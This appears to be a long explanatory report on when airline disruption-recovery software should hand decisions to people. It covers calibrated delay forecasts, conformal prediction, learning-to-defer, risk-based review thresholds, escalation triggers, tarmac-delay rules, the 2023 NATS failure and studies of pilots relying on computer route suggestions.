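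One source of p is a calibrated prediction. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time. Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) forecast a range of possible delays for each flight in *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights*. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) describes a similar tool, which trains a separate model for each five-minute limit from 0 to 60 minutes to estimate the chance that the delay exceeds it. Because the models are separate, they might give a higher chance of exceeding 45 minutes than of exceeding 40. The tool prevents this by capping each probability at the one for the previous limit. The value at 45 minutes would supply the 4% in the crew example.

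A delay model covers only one kind of error. The airline would have to estimate others, such as false maintenance records or misread messages, from its own logs. Those logs cannot record what would have happened if controllers had carried out the plans they rejected.

Conformal prediction is a way to calibrate a model using its past errors on cases kept out of its training. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the basic rule. To keep the miss rate at or below ε with N past errors, sort them from smallest to largest and take number k, where

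k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 past flights and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 25 minutes, the airline adds 25 minutes to the next forecast and can expect the actual delay to exceed that adjusted forecast on at most one flight in ten. The guarantee holds only if the new flight is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, so it does not cover a flight during a historic snowstorm.

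An airline can also run several models on the same disruption and treat a wide spread of answers as a warning. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) cites work that runs a neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off, which predicted delays across several airports with a median error of 5.8 minutes a day and well-calibrated ranges. The paper also notes that uncertainty grows the further ahead a model predicts, so the third day of a three-day plan should have a higher p than the first.

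The spread between the models' predictions needs calibrating. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) compared the spread between its models with their actual errors on 15,000 cases. The ranges had to extend about 3.3 times the spread, plus a small allowance, on either side of the prediction to cover all 14 quantities at once in 95% of cases. Agreement is also weak evidence when all the models learned from the same records, because they will share any error in those records.

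An airline can also measure how far today's situation is from anything in its records, using features such as the number of closed airports and the number of crews close to their limits. The flight-test monitor similarly compares the current flight with its nearest past cases and uses conformal prediction to decide when to raise an alert. A large distance means that very little experience supports the estimate of p. That is a good reason to ignore a low estimate, though it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

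### The reject option and learning to defer

Pattern-recognition researchers studied a similar problem long before airlines had recovery software. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a recognition system should decline to classify an input, now known as the reject option. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Chow's model says the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining.

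Chow's rule is the special case of the review formula in which the reviewer catches every error (h = 1) and never rejects a good plan (f = 0). The threshold is then (c + D) / L, which in the example is 450 / 60,000, or 0.75%. Allowing for an imperfect reviewer roughly triples it to 2.3%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. An airline could similarly set separate thresholds for aircraft swaps, crew changes and cancellations.

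A fixed penalty for abstaining doesn't account for what the person who takes over is good at. Learning to defer trains the model to account for it. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) compared the two approaches using three simulated types of decision-maker. When both models handed over the same share of cases, the one that had learned to defer was more accurate because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a consistent method for training such a model, meaning that with enough data the model approaches the best possible division of work.

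Recent papers extend this to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves guarantees for choosing among experts (people or other models) with different costs. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), using each expert has a known cost on top of the cost of any mistakes.

In a control centre, the fee affects which reviewer is the better choice. Suppose p is 8% and both reviewers reject 5% of good plans. A supervisor catches 60% of errors and costs €450 in time and waiting. The duty manager, who is busier, catches 80% and costs €1,500. If a wrong plan would cost €60,000, the average total is about €2,740 with the supervisor and €2,830 with the duty manager. If it would cost €150,000, the totals are about €5,620 and €4,270, so the duty manager is cheaper despite the higher fee.

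*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates each expert's chance of being right separately from the model's own answer. An airline could use these estimates to see where a particular reviewer is weak. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of experts, which suits a control centre that works in shifts.

None of these papers is about airline recovery, and their methods need many training cases that include both the right answer and what each expert would have said. A duty manager may review only a few large plans a week, and nobody knows for certain which plan would have been best. For now, the simple formula with rough values is probably more useful to an airline than a trained system.

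### Many small risks in one plan

At SWISS, controllers accepted about 33 solver changes for every plan they published. If each change has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the plan is

1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 28%

For a plan with 100 changes, it is 63%.

An airline that applied its threshold to each change separately would miss the combined risk. Suppose one wrong change costs €5,000 and the other values stay the same. The threshold for a single change is then 25%, so a change with a 1% risk goes through without review. For a plan with 33 changes, the average loss is 33 × 1% × €5,000, or €1,650. Only the 28% of plans that contain an error incur this loss, so those plans lose about €5,800 each on average. The threshold for the plan is therefore about 22%, and a plan with a 28% risk should get a review.

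The review is only narrowly worthwhile in this example, which assumes that someone can check 33 changes for €50. If the work cost €350, the review would no longer be worth doing. A faster way to check large plans would therefore change which plans are worth checking.

Errors in a real plan are rarely independent. If all 33 changes depend on one maintenance record that has a 1% chance of being false, the plan's chance of error is only 1%, but if the record is false, all 33 changes fail together. The damage may be much more than 33 times that of one error, because the spare aircraft and crews that could absorb one failure can't absorb 33. Changes can also be sound separately but wrong together, as when two flights rely on the last reserve crew. The airline should therefore estimate p and L for the plan as a whole.

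### Calibration on the worst days

Severe disruption is so rare that a model can look well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about it. Xu and Hansen (2025), in *Identification and Characterization for Disruptions in the U.S. National Airspace System (NAS)*, grouped 4,869 days between 2010 and July 2024 into types by delays and cancellations, leaving out the worst of the pandemic. The two most disrupted types made up about 2% of the days, or roughly seven days a year. On those days airlines cancelled 20 to 25% of flights, compared with 1 to 2% on the smoothest days.

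Suppose a model gives every recommendation a 2% chance of being wrong, and the airline receives the same number of recommendations each day. On ordinary days 1.5% are wrong, and on the worst 2% of days 26% are. The error rate over the year is almost exactly 2%, so the model passes a test of its overall calibration. But its estimate is always below the 2.3% threshold, so nobody reviews any recommendations, even on the worst days.

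*TailBooster* (2026) describes the same weakness in flight-delay models, which perform well in normal conditions but fail in extreme ones because the records contain so few extreme cases. It addresses this by generating artificial extreme cases that are operationally possible.

Adding more records from abnormal periods can make a delay model less accurate. *Aeolus* (2025) trained models on flights from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on flights from September and October 2020. Models trained only on July and August were about four percentage points more accurate on average than models trained on March to August.

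An alarm based on delays alone could also easily miss a bad day, because a cancelled flight has no arrival delay. On one of Xu and Hansen's two worst types of day, airlines cancelled a quarter of their flights, but the average arrival delay was only 14 minutes, about the same as on days with a slight disturbance in the eastern United States.

A single safety margin for all days will be too wide on easy days and too narrow on hard ones. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) describes this limitation for conformal prediction in general. One solution is to calibrate each type of day separately. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) tests this idea on ambulance journeys, with a separate calibration for each priority class.

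Airlines would run short of data if they did the same. With seven severely disrupted days on record, conformal prediction can't guarantee a miss rate below one in eight, because the next such day has a one in eight chance of being the worst so far. A threshold of 2.3% would need more than 40 such days, or about six years of records, and the airline's fleet, timetable and software would probably all have changed by then. Counting individual flights would give a larger sample, but flights caught in the same storm are not independent.

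The review formula also produces awkward results on such days. Reviewers are rushed and waiting is expensive, so the threshold may rise to the 36% in the first table, and a recommendation with a 26% chance of being wrong would go through without review. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula only compares carrying out the plan with reviewing it in a hurry. It would probably be better to have the solver produce a smaller plan for only the next few hours, which people can check faster and which does less damage if it is wrong.

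### Where costs jump

The cost of a delay can rise sharply when it passes a legal limit. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026), passengers can claim compensation if they arrive more than three hours late. They receive €250 for journeys of up to 1,500 kilometres, €400 for longer journeys within the EU and for other journeys of up to 3,500 kilometres, and €600 for the rest. The airline may halve the €600 if the delay is no more than four hours.

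| Arrival delay | 180 passengers, 1,200 km | 240 passengers, transatlantic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 55 min | €0 | €0 |
| 3 h 05 min | €45,000 | €72,000 |
| 4 h 05 min | €45,000 | €144,000 |

These totals assume that every passenger claims. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026) report that the reform leaves the three-hour limit and the amounts unchanged. SkyRefund, a company that handles such claims, says in *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) that most of the new rules apply from 23 October 2027.

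A cost tool that uses only the most likely arrival time can miss the jump in compensation at three hours. If the short flight will most likely arrive 2 hours 50 minutes late, the tool shows no compensation, but a 35% chance of passing three hours would make the average cost €15,750. A delay model whose limits stop at 60 minutes can't estimate that chance, so the airline would need to add limits at three and four hours.

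The jump also means that the same forecasting error needs more scrutiny when a flight is due to arrive close to a legal limit. If a plan brings the short flight in 2 hours 50 minutes late, a further 15 minutes could cost €45,000, so the threshold is about 3%. If the plan brings it in one hour late, the same 15 minutes might cost €1,500, and the threshold is 65%. A simple rule would be to flag any plan in which the likely range of an arrival time includes one of the legal limits.

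Airlines don't owe compensation for delays caused by extraordinary circumstances such as dangerous weather, so L is lower on many bad days. However, they must prove that they could not have avoided the delay even by taking all reasonable measures. This may be harder to prove if the log shows that a controller rejected a plan that would have got everyone there on time.

The reform should make these estimates easier to check. Passengers will have nine months to claim, so within about a year of a disruption an airline could compare its forecast costs with most of the actual claims.

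Some time limits are obligations that the airline can't trade off against financial costs. After two hours on the tarmac at an EU airport, the aircraft must go somewhere passengers can get off, unless safety, security, immigration or air traffic control reasons prevent it. The airline should treat that limit as a hard constraint.

### An illustrative set of risk classes

Controllers can't work through a formula for every plan during a disruption, but the airline can do it in advance for a few classes of plan. In the formula, L is the consequence of an error. Reversibility lowers the effective loss, because an error that staff notice and undo in time costs little. If they can undo four in five errors at almost no cost, a possible loss of €60,000 counts as €12,000, and the threshold rises from 2.3% to 11%.

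The table uses the original values for everything except the loss. Each percentage is the value of p above which a review pays.

| Loss if a wrong plan runs its course | Staff can undo four in five errors | Staff can undo half | Staff can undo none |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | Low (85%) | Low (45%) | Low (25%) |
| €60,000 | Medium (11%) | Medium (4.6%) | Medium (2.3%) |
| €300,000 | Medium (2.3%) | High (0.9%) | High (0.5%) |
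| Any effect on flight safety | High | High | High |
| Breaks a hard constraint | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Low-risk plans can go ahead without a review, and staff check a sample afterwards. The probability that the software's recommendation is wrong, p, should rarely reach the thresholds for these plans, because software that was wrong more than a quarter of the time would hardly be worth using. Medium-risk plans need a review when p exceeds the figure in the table.

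High-risk plans always need human sign-off, because an airline can seldom show that the probability of an error is low enough to skip it. To be 95% confident that this probability is below 1%, the airline would need about 300 comparable plans in a row without an error. The approvals that the law requires from captains, dispatchers and mechanics apply in every risk class.

An airline can sometimes move a plan to a lower risk class by changing the order of its steps. Suppose a €300,000 plan cancels a flight and sends its aircraft elsewhere. If controllers prepare the aircraft and crew first, and announce the cancellation only when the aircraft has to leave, they can undo most errors until then. This moves the plan from the right-hand column to the left, and from high risk to medium.

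## When a decision is escalated, and to whom

A risk threshold identifies the plans that need a second opinion. The airline also has to decide who gives it, what that person needs to see, and what happens if they don't answer in time. An escalation trigger is an observable condition that moves a decision to another person or a higher level.

Airlines publish little about what triggers escalation. Delta's *Contingency Plan for Lengthy Tarmac Delays* (2024) mentions "established trigger points" but gives no values. After its breakdown in December 2022, Southwest Airlines (2023) found that it had needed objective criteria for escalating its response, and has since added some to a dashboard. According to NTD's *Southwest Airlines Unveils System Upgrades Amid Efforts to Ward Off Future Meltdowns*, the dashboard sends an alert when the operation crosses certain thresholds, but the chief executive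 did not disclose which data it tracks.

### Seven triggers

The following scheme is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

| Trigger | What staff or software observe | Who gets the call | What that person receives | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or contradictory data | A record is old, or two systems disagree | The desk that owns the record | Both entries, their times and the flights that depend on them | Leave that aircraft or crew out of the plan and plan the rest |
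| High model uncertainty | A wide forecast range, or few similar days on record | The desk supervisor | The range, and the best plan at each end of it | Take only the steps that suit both ends |
| Large plan | More than 20 flights or ten crews change | The duty manager | A summary, the last moment to undo it and a smaller alternative | Use the smaller plan |
| Disagreement between desks | One desk rejects what another has approved | The duty manager | Each desk's objection and the cost of each option | Leave the disputed aircraft or crew where it is |
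| Repeated overrides | Controllers reject far more recommendations than usual | The supervisor and the software team | The rejected plans and the reasons | Stop any automatic action of that type |
| Approaching deadline | The time left barely covers deciding and acting | The next senior person on shift | The remaining options and when each expires | Carry out a default agreed beforehand |
| A person's own doubt | Someone asks for help | Any supervisor | The concern in that person's own words | Pause the step if it can wait; never proceed over a safety concern |

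The right person to call depends on the question, and is not always the most senior. A duty manager can settle a dispute over the last reserve crew, but she would need the maintenance desk to find out whether a mechanic finished a check.

The Brazilian control centre already escalates crew changes according to their size. Its crew controllers rearrange crews several times a day, and Fogaça and colleagues report that a crew supervisor is always available to validate extensive changes. Software would need a numerical threshold for "extensive", and a controller could stay below it by splitting one large plan into three small ones. Counting all changes made in the past hour toward the threshold would prevent this.

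Overrides need to be compared with the normal override rate. Suppose controllers see 100 recommendations a day and reject one in five, independently of each other. By chance alone, they will reject three in a row on nearly half of all days. Five in a row should happen on about one day in 40, so it is a more useful trigger for escalation. At Alaska Airlines, where dispatchers declined about two thirds of the suggested routes, even five in a row would be unremarkable.

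The airline has to set the deadline for escalating a decision by working backwards from the last moment the option is available. If a reserve crew needs two and a half hours to travel and prepare for an 18:00 departure, someone must call the crew by 15:30. The duty manager needs ten minutes to decide, and the controller should allow ten more in case she doesn't answer and a deputy has to take over. The alert should therefore go out at 15:10.

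A person's doubt is the only escalation trigger that covers problems nobody thought to list. To escalate a plan, a controller should not need proof that it is wrong, because a controller who had proof would reject the plan.

### From the desk to the crisis team

Escalation typically runs from the desk controller to the desk's supervisor, then to the duty manager, and finally to a crisis team. The Brazilian centre has the first three levels. Aircraft IT (2011) describes an arrangement for airlines with a hub control centre, in which that centre and the operations control centre step in only for complex, uncertain situations involving several parties. The operations control centre makes the final decision, except in emergencies.

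AERPS's *Airline Crisis Management Centre (CMC) Models* (2024), a template for airline crisis rooms, puts a crisis director in charge of representatives from flight operations, engineering, cabin crew, security, insurance and other departments. One desk is either spare or used by the operations control duty manager, depending on the day. If she moves there, someone else has to take over her shift, because most of the airline's flights will still need a duty manager.

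A ladder can also slow people down. On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, shut down. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* describes four levels of engineering support:

- Level 1 engineers are always on site and know a little about 50 to 60 systems
- Level 2 engineers know about five systems well
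- Level 3 engineers are design experts, but they may not change live systems
- Level 4 is the manufacturer

The failure occurred at 8.32am, according to Grampian Online's *Engineer’s password problem contributed to air traffic control failure*, and the Level 1 engineer contacted a Level 2 colleague 34 minutes later. The Level 2 engineer was on call at home and, when remote fixes failed, needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Because the team followed its escalation protocol, it did not ask for Level 3 help for more than three hours or call the manufacturer for more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

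If each level had been allowed only half an hour before the next one joined, the manufacturer would have been on the phone by 10:02. It might have found the solution before flight restrictions began at 11:00, although testing and restarting the system would have taken longer. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the manufacturer said the engineers' earlier work helped it rule out several causes quickly.

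NATS also made decisions jointly, so no single person was accountable for managing the whole incident. An airline controller who escalates a problem should therefore know who is now responsible for it. The controller remains responsible for the decision until the duty manager accepts it.

BTW Media reports that the final update, in June 2026, listed all 34 of the review's recommendations as completed or embedded.

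### A clock the airline cannot move

The US tarmac-delay rule is the best-documented case of a deadline that forces escalation. eCFR's *Contingency Plan for Lengthy Tarmac Delays* requires airlines to let passengers at a US airport leave the aircraft within three hours on the tarmac for a domestic flight, or four for an international one. The airline must also tell passengers the status of the delay after 30 minutes, and provide food and water within two hours unless the captain decides that this would be unsafe.

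A departing flight complies if, within three or four hours of the main door closing, it starts returning to a place where passengers can get off. On taxiways outside the airline's control, the return counts as started when someone asks the tower or airport authority for permission to return. Arriving flights have no such allowance, and a diverted flight counts as an arrival until its passengers have had a chance to get off.

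The *Tarmac Delay Plan* of Omni Air International, a charter airline, sets out the rule as a timetable. System Control is Omni's operations control centre.

| Length of a domestic delay | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:30 | System Control contacts the pilots; the crew explain the delay and start checking the cabin |
| 1:00 | The crew update passengers |
| 1:30 | The crew give another update and start serving food, which they must finish within 30 minutes |
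| 2:00 | The crew give another update; an aircraft with no food on board must be back at a gate with its door open |
| 2:15 | System Control starts evaluating a return and arranging a gate |
| 2:30 | The crew update passengers |
| 3:00 | The aircraft must be at a gate with its door open |

For international flights, the last two gate steps come an hour later. Omni also specifies who takes over when someone fails to act. If the pilots don't make an announcement, the purser must. If the ground handler can't reach the airport departments it needs, System Control contacts them.

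Under Delta's plan, its operations centre makes the decisions, and its airports must allow at least 30 minutes, or up to 60 at larger ones, for the aircraft to return and passengers to get off. A large airport would need the decision by the two-hour mark to have the door open at three hours. Omni's trigger of 2 hours 15 minutes would be too late there, so a good trigger time depends on the airport.

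American Airlines' *Tarmac delay contingency plan* names a control person to coordinate each local team and communicate with the central operations centres. Advanced Air's *Contingency Plan for Lengthy Tarmac Delays* (2024) has a shorter escalation chain, in which the Director of Stations "and/or" the Director of Operations deals directly with the airport. That probably works in a small company, but each director could read "and/or" to mean that the other is handling it.

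An airline may keep passengers on board past the limit only if the captain has a safety or security reason, or if air traffic control advises the captain that returning would significantly disrupt the airport. A duty manager cannot make an exception to save the flight. After a violation, the airline must send the government an explanation within 30 days, with a certification signed by a named person.

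An airline can have a deadline and still lack the staff or gates to meet it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Southwest Airlines Co. 2015-1-10* (2015) found that Southwest had broken the three-hour tarmac limit and lacked the resources to carry out its own plan. American Airlines was later fined $4.1 million, the largest fine for tarmac delays at the time, according to Air Freight News' *American Airlines hit with largest-ever tarmac delay fine*.

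### Too early or too late

At 2:15, a flight waiting to take off might leave in ten minutes or not at all. If it returns to the gate, it loses its place in the queue, and if it waits, there may be no time to return. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined the same dilemma in air traffic control. Under proposals known as "free flight", pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other, and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases.

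No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents that could happen in one. In the exercise they report in detail, four air traffic controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot, all experienced, studied mocked-up pages from future handbooks. They then worked on the problem together around a static radar picture. The researchers filmed the session, and they set no hard time limit so that the group could explore as many solutions as possible.

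In the incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting a climb. Its altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment might also have failed. The aircraft was heading for its home base, so it might continue there or land at the nearest suitable airport.

One air traffic controller proposed taking control of all incoming flights and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the airspace needed. The group then considered asking all pilots to announce their manoeuvres, but a busy controller could not listen to them all. Controlling only the first few aircraft might make things worse, because those behind would still choose their own routes. A general warning would help little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one participant asked, "do we have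 to do anything?" The group agreed on none of the options and left the problem to the pilots.

Dekker and Woods concluded that the participants had to decide when to intervene together with how many aircraft to control and how tightly. An early intervention had to be broad because nobody yet knew which flights the problem would affect, which made it hard to justify and created a lot of work. A late intervention could be limited to a few aircraft, but they would need detailed instructions with little time left. Other exercises in the series, which involved turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure, showed the same connection.

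A computed alarm doesn't remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to choose its threshold. A person may have to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation if the threshold is high, or get an alarm before it means much if it is low. Dekker and Woods argue that such alarms usually come too early or too late, but they base this on other research rather than on measurements from the exercise. Their evidence from the exercise comes from a small group discussing an imaginary system without time pressure. It shows convincingly why the choice is hard, but not how often a particular alarm in an airline would be mistimed.

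Experience may not help people much in judging when to intervene. After a close call, they tend to intervene earlier, but then they can't tell whether they needed to, and they may gradually go back to waiting.

### Is anyone coping?

Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is a departure from what people expect of the process, such as a late aircraft. An exception is a judgement that the people or systems dealing with the anomaly are not coping, or soon won't be.

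Suppose one flight is 90 minutes late, but the crew desk has found a reserve crew and rebooked the connecting passengers with the passenger desk's help. The delay is large but doesn't need escalation. Another flight is only 15 minutes late, but the aircraft desk and the crew desk each think the other is checking the duty limit, so neither is. A trigger based on minutes of delay would flag the first flight and miss the second.

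Software can detect some signs that people are struggling, such as unanswered messages, a growing queue at one desk, or a flight that controllers have retimed four times. But the staff at a quiet desk may be coping well or may have given up, so a supervisor still needs to go and ask. Dekker and Woods cite research showing that effective supervisors look for information rather than wait for reports.

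They recommend software that continuously indicates how hard it is to keep the operation on target, so that a supervisor could ask what the difficulty is before the software reaches its limit. Displays should show what might happen next and make unusual patterns visible at a glance. People should also be able to intervene without taking full control. In one exercise, participants found it easier to tell aircraft in general which area to avoid than to direct each one.

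A recovery solver could follow this advice by showing how many legal crew plans it can still find. If it finds 12 at 14:00, five at 14:30 and one at 15:00, the airline is running out of options even though no flight has broken a limit. The controller could then tell the solver not to use the last reserve crew, instead of taking over the whole problem.

### Whether earlier warnings solve the problem

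The exercise did not test these recommendations. An invented example suggests what a trend warning could achieve. A crew must depart by 18:00, and the expected departure keeps slipping:

- at 15:30 it is 17:15
- at 16:00 it is 17:30
- at 16:30 it is 17:45

At this rate the crew's margin runs out at 17:00. If an alarm sounds only then, a reserve crew that needs two and a half hours can't leave until 19:30. A controller who sees the trend could call the reserve crew at 16:00 for an 18:30 departure, but she can't tell from the trend whether that crew will be needed. If the delay stops growing at 17:45, the original crew can still fly and the airline has used up a reserve crew unnecessarily.

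Staged escalation helps more, because the early steps can take little effort. At 16:00 the crew desk can reserve the spare crew for this flight and confirm its availability with a telephone call. The desk can wait until 16:30 to call the crew in. By then the evidence is better, although the earliest departure with that crew has moved to 19:00. If an unnecessary call-out costs €2,000 and a necessary one saves €6,000, calling the crew in is worthwhile once the chance of needing it exceeds one in four. The controller still faces the dilemma, but only over one crew and with most of the preparation done.

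There is less agreement about giving other organisations early notice. NATS first formally contacted Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic flow across Europe, at 10:43, more than two hours after its system failed. Most airlines and airports could not discuss the problem directly with NATS until 11:45. They firmly told the Civil Aviation Authority review that they would prefer an early warning even if the problem went away. NATS worried that precautionary warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented. The review panel recommended that NATS consider giving earlier notice and frequent updates, ideally at prearranged times.

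A message that needs a decision should include a deadline and look different from a warning that only helps people prepare. For example, "A problem may affect crews after 16:00, next update at 14:30" lets a controller check reserve crews without cancelling anything. Southwest has created a "common escalation language" that may serve this purpose, but it has not published the wording.

### When escalations overload the people who answer them

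If the triggers produce 40 escalations an hour and each takes three minutes, that is 120 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies two controllers.

Two controllers are not enough in practice, because escalations don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and take three minutes on average, with the variation that standard queueing models assume, the average wait for two controllers is

3 × r² / (1 − r²) minutes

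where r is the share of their time that the escalations take up.

| Escalations an hour | Share of two controllers' time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 75% | 4 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 28 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With a third controller, the average wait at 40 escalated decisions an hour falls to a little over a minute. But if a storm brings 50 an hour, two controllers fall behind by ten every hour. After two hours, 20 decisions are waiting and a new one waits half an hour, by which time many recovery options will have disappeared.

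Disruption also sets off several triggers at once. A single plan might be large, uncertain, based on an old record and close to its deadline. If the software sends a separate message for each of these four triggers, ten such plans produce the 40 escalations in the example. Combining the messages for each plan reduces that to ten longer escalations. At six minutes each, they take up half of two controllers' time, and the average wait is about two minutes.

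A question that expires in five minutes should come before one that arrived earlier but can wait 40 minutes. If the queue is still too long, the airline can raise some of its thresholds, since the review formula already counts waiting as a drawback. It can't raise them for legal limits or safety concerns, so someone must always be free to answer those questions.

### What happens if nobody answers

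An unanswered escalation should go to a deputy first. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the software should apply a default that a duty manager approved in advance, for example at the start of the shift, so that a person has still made the decision.

Holding the current plan is a good default when that plan still works. For example, if nobody reviews an overnight aircraft swap that would save fuel, the airline loses only a small saving. When one record is doubtful, it is usually better to leave out the affected aircraft and continue with the rest. A timed veto suits small changes that staff can easily undo.

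Holding the current plan becomes harmful when that plan is failing. Suppose a recommended aircraft swap has a 5% chance of being wrong, which would cost €60,000, so making the swap without review costs €3,000 on average. Holding costs €100 a minute in delays, and after 20 minutes the crew can no longer legally complete the flight, which adds €40,000. Waiting ten minutes for the duty manager costs €1,000 and is reasonable if she is likely to answer. Waiting 25 minutes costs €42,500. A better default would be to hold for ten minutes and then make the swap if she has not answered.

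The tarmac rule follows similar reasoning. Leaving the aircraft where it is would be easiest, but after three hours passengers must have a chance to get off unless the captain or air traffic control gives one of the permitted reasons.

Stopping everything can also do great harm, as it did at NATS. The system had misread one flight's route and calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut itself down to avoid passing false data to air traffic controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same flight plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handles in a typical busy hour.

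No safety incidents were reported as a direct result, but cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The review panel still thought the design should have handled the faulty data better, for example by quarantining it.

When the law requires a captain, dispatcher or mechanic to agree, no default can replace that agreement. If that person doesn't answer, the flight can't depart, however much the delay costs.

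The airline should also count how often its defaults take effect. A single default might mean that the duty manager was on another call, but five in an hour suggest that the control centre is no longer coping, and the next call should go to the crisis team.

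## How people judge computer recommendations under time pressure

When a risky plan reaches the duty manager, the airline relies on her to notice anything wrong with it. In the invented review example, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong plans. Real catch rates depend on the reviewer, the problem and the software, and also seem to depend on how much of the problem the reviewer has studied before seeing the computer's answer.

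The most detailed evidence from airline work is more than 30 years old. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms with varying amounts of help from a computer. For one of the four cases, they deliberately chose a storm for which the computer gave bad advice.

### Three versions of one planning tool

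The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each version of the tool:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points on a map. The computer filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Routes on request.** The pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
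- **Automatic suggestion.** The pilot had both of these functions, but the computer also showed him a route as soon as the case began. That route avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

All three versions gave access to the same weather data, including the current radar picture and a one-hour forecast. After about 90 minutes of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

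| Case | Choice counted | Sketching only | Routes on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, which was sound | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | A northern route, which used less fuel | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | The computer's route, which was poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | A northern route, shorter but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

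### When the computer's advice was sound

In case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oregon to Illinois, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route turned back towards the destination soon after passing the storm. Six of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes stayed farther north for longer.

Layton and colleagues consider all of these routes reasonable, but the groups thought about the problem differently. A pilot who was sketching a route had to choose one leg at a time. When he reached the point where he could turn, he zoomed in, saw how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at the whole route on a national map and concluded that it was fine.

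The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but hadn't realised this would matter in case 1. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty in that case themselves, much as the pilots with the automatic suggestion did.

Case 2 shows that pilots who rely on sketching alone can choose a worse route. A flight from Oakland to Illinois could pass north or south of a line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller on the radar, but flights on that side faced headwinds instead of the tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind display, whereas the computer took the wind into account automatically.

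### When the computer's advice was poor

In case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some too high to fly over. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When asked to avoid all turbulence and rain, it found an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can change quickly, and these two could have merged across the route.

A western route was better, but a pilot with the automatic suggestion saw the eastern route first. To see the western one, he had to sketch it himself or change the computer's limits to allow light turbulence and light rain.

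Four of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could request routes and one of those who could only sketch. Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, but the difference was only three pilots. The 1994 paper gives no significance test for it, and a standard calculation gives about a 30% chance of a gap at least this wide if the design made no difference. The route differences in cases 1 and 2 were statistically significant.

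Sketching did not prevent poor choices either. One pilot, with no suggestion from the computer, chose the eastern route because he looked only at the nearest storms when picking each leg. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots studied the forecast map while planning the first part of the flight, when they should have looked at the current weather.

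### Why "overtrust" is too simple an explanation

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic-suggestion group worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of the sketching pilots. A manager would want a careful reviewer to do the same, so the four pilots who accepted the suggestion had probably thought about it first.

Layton and colleagues trace the error to the order in which the pilots did things. Several of them:

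1. saw the computer's eastern route
2. produced a western route to compare with it
3. found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route
4. rejected the western route for that reason
5. went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved or grew

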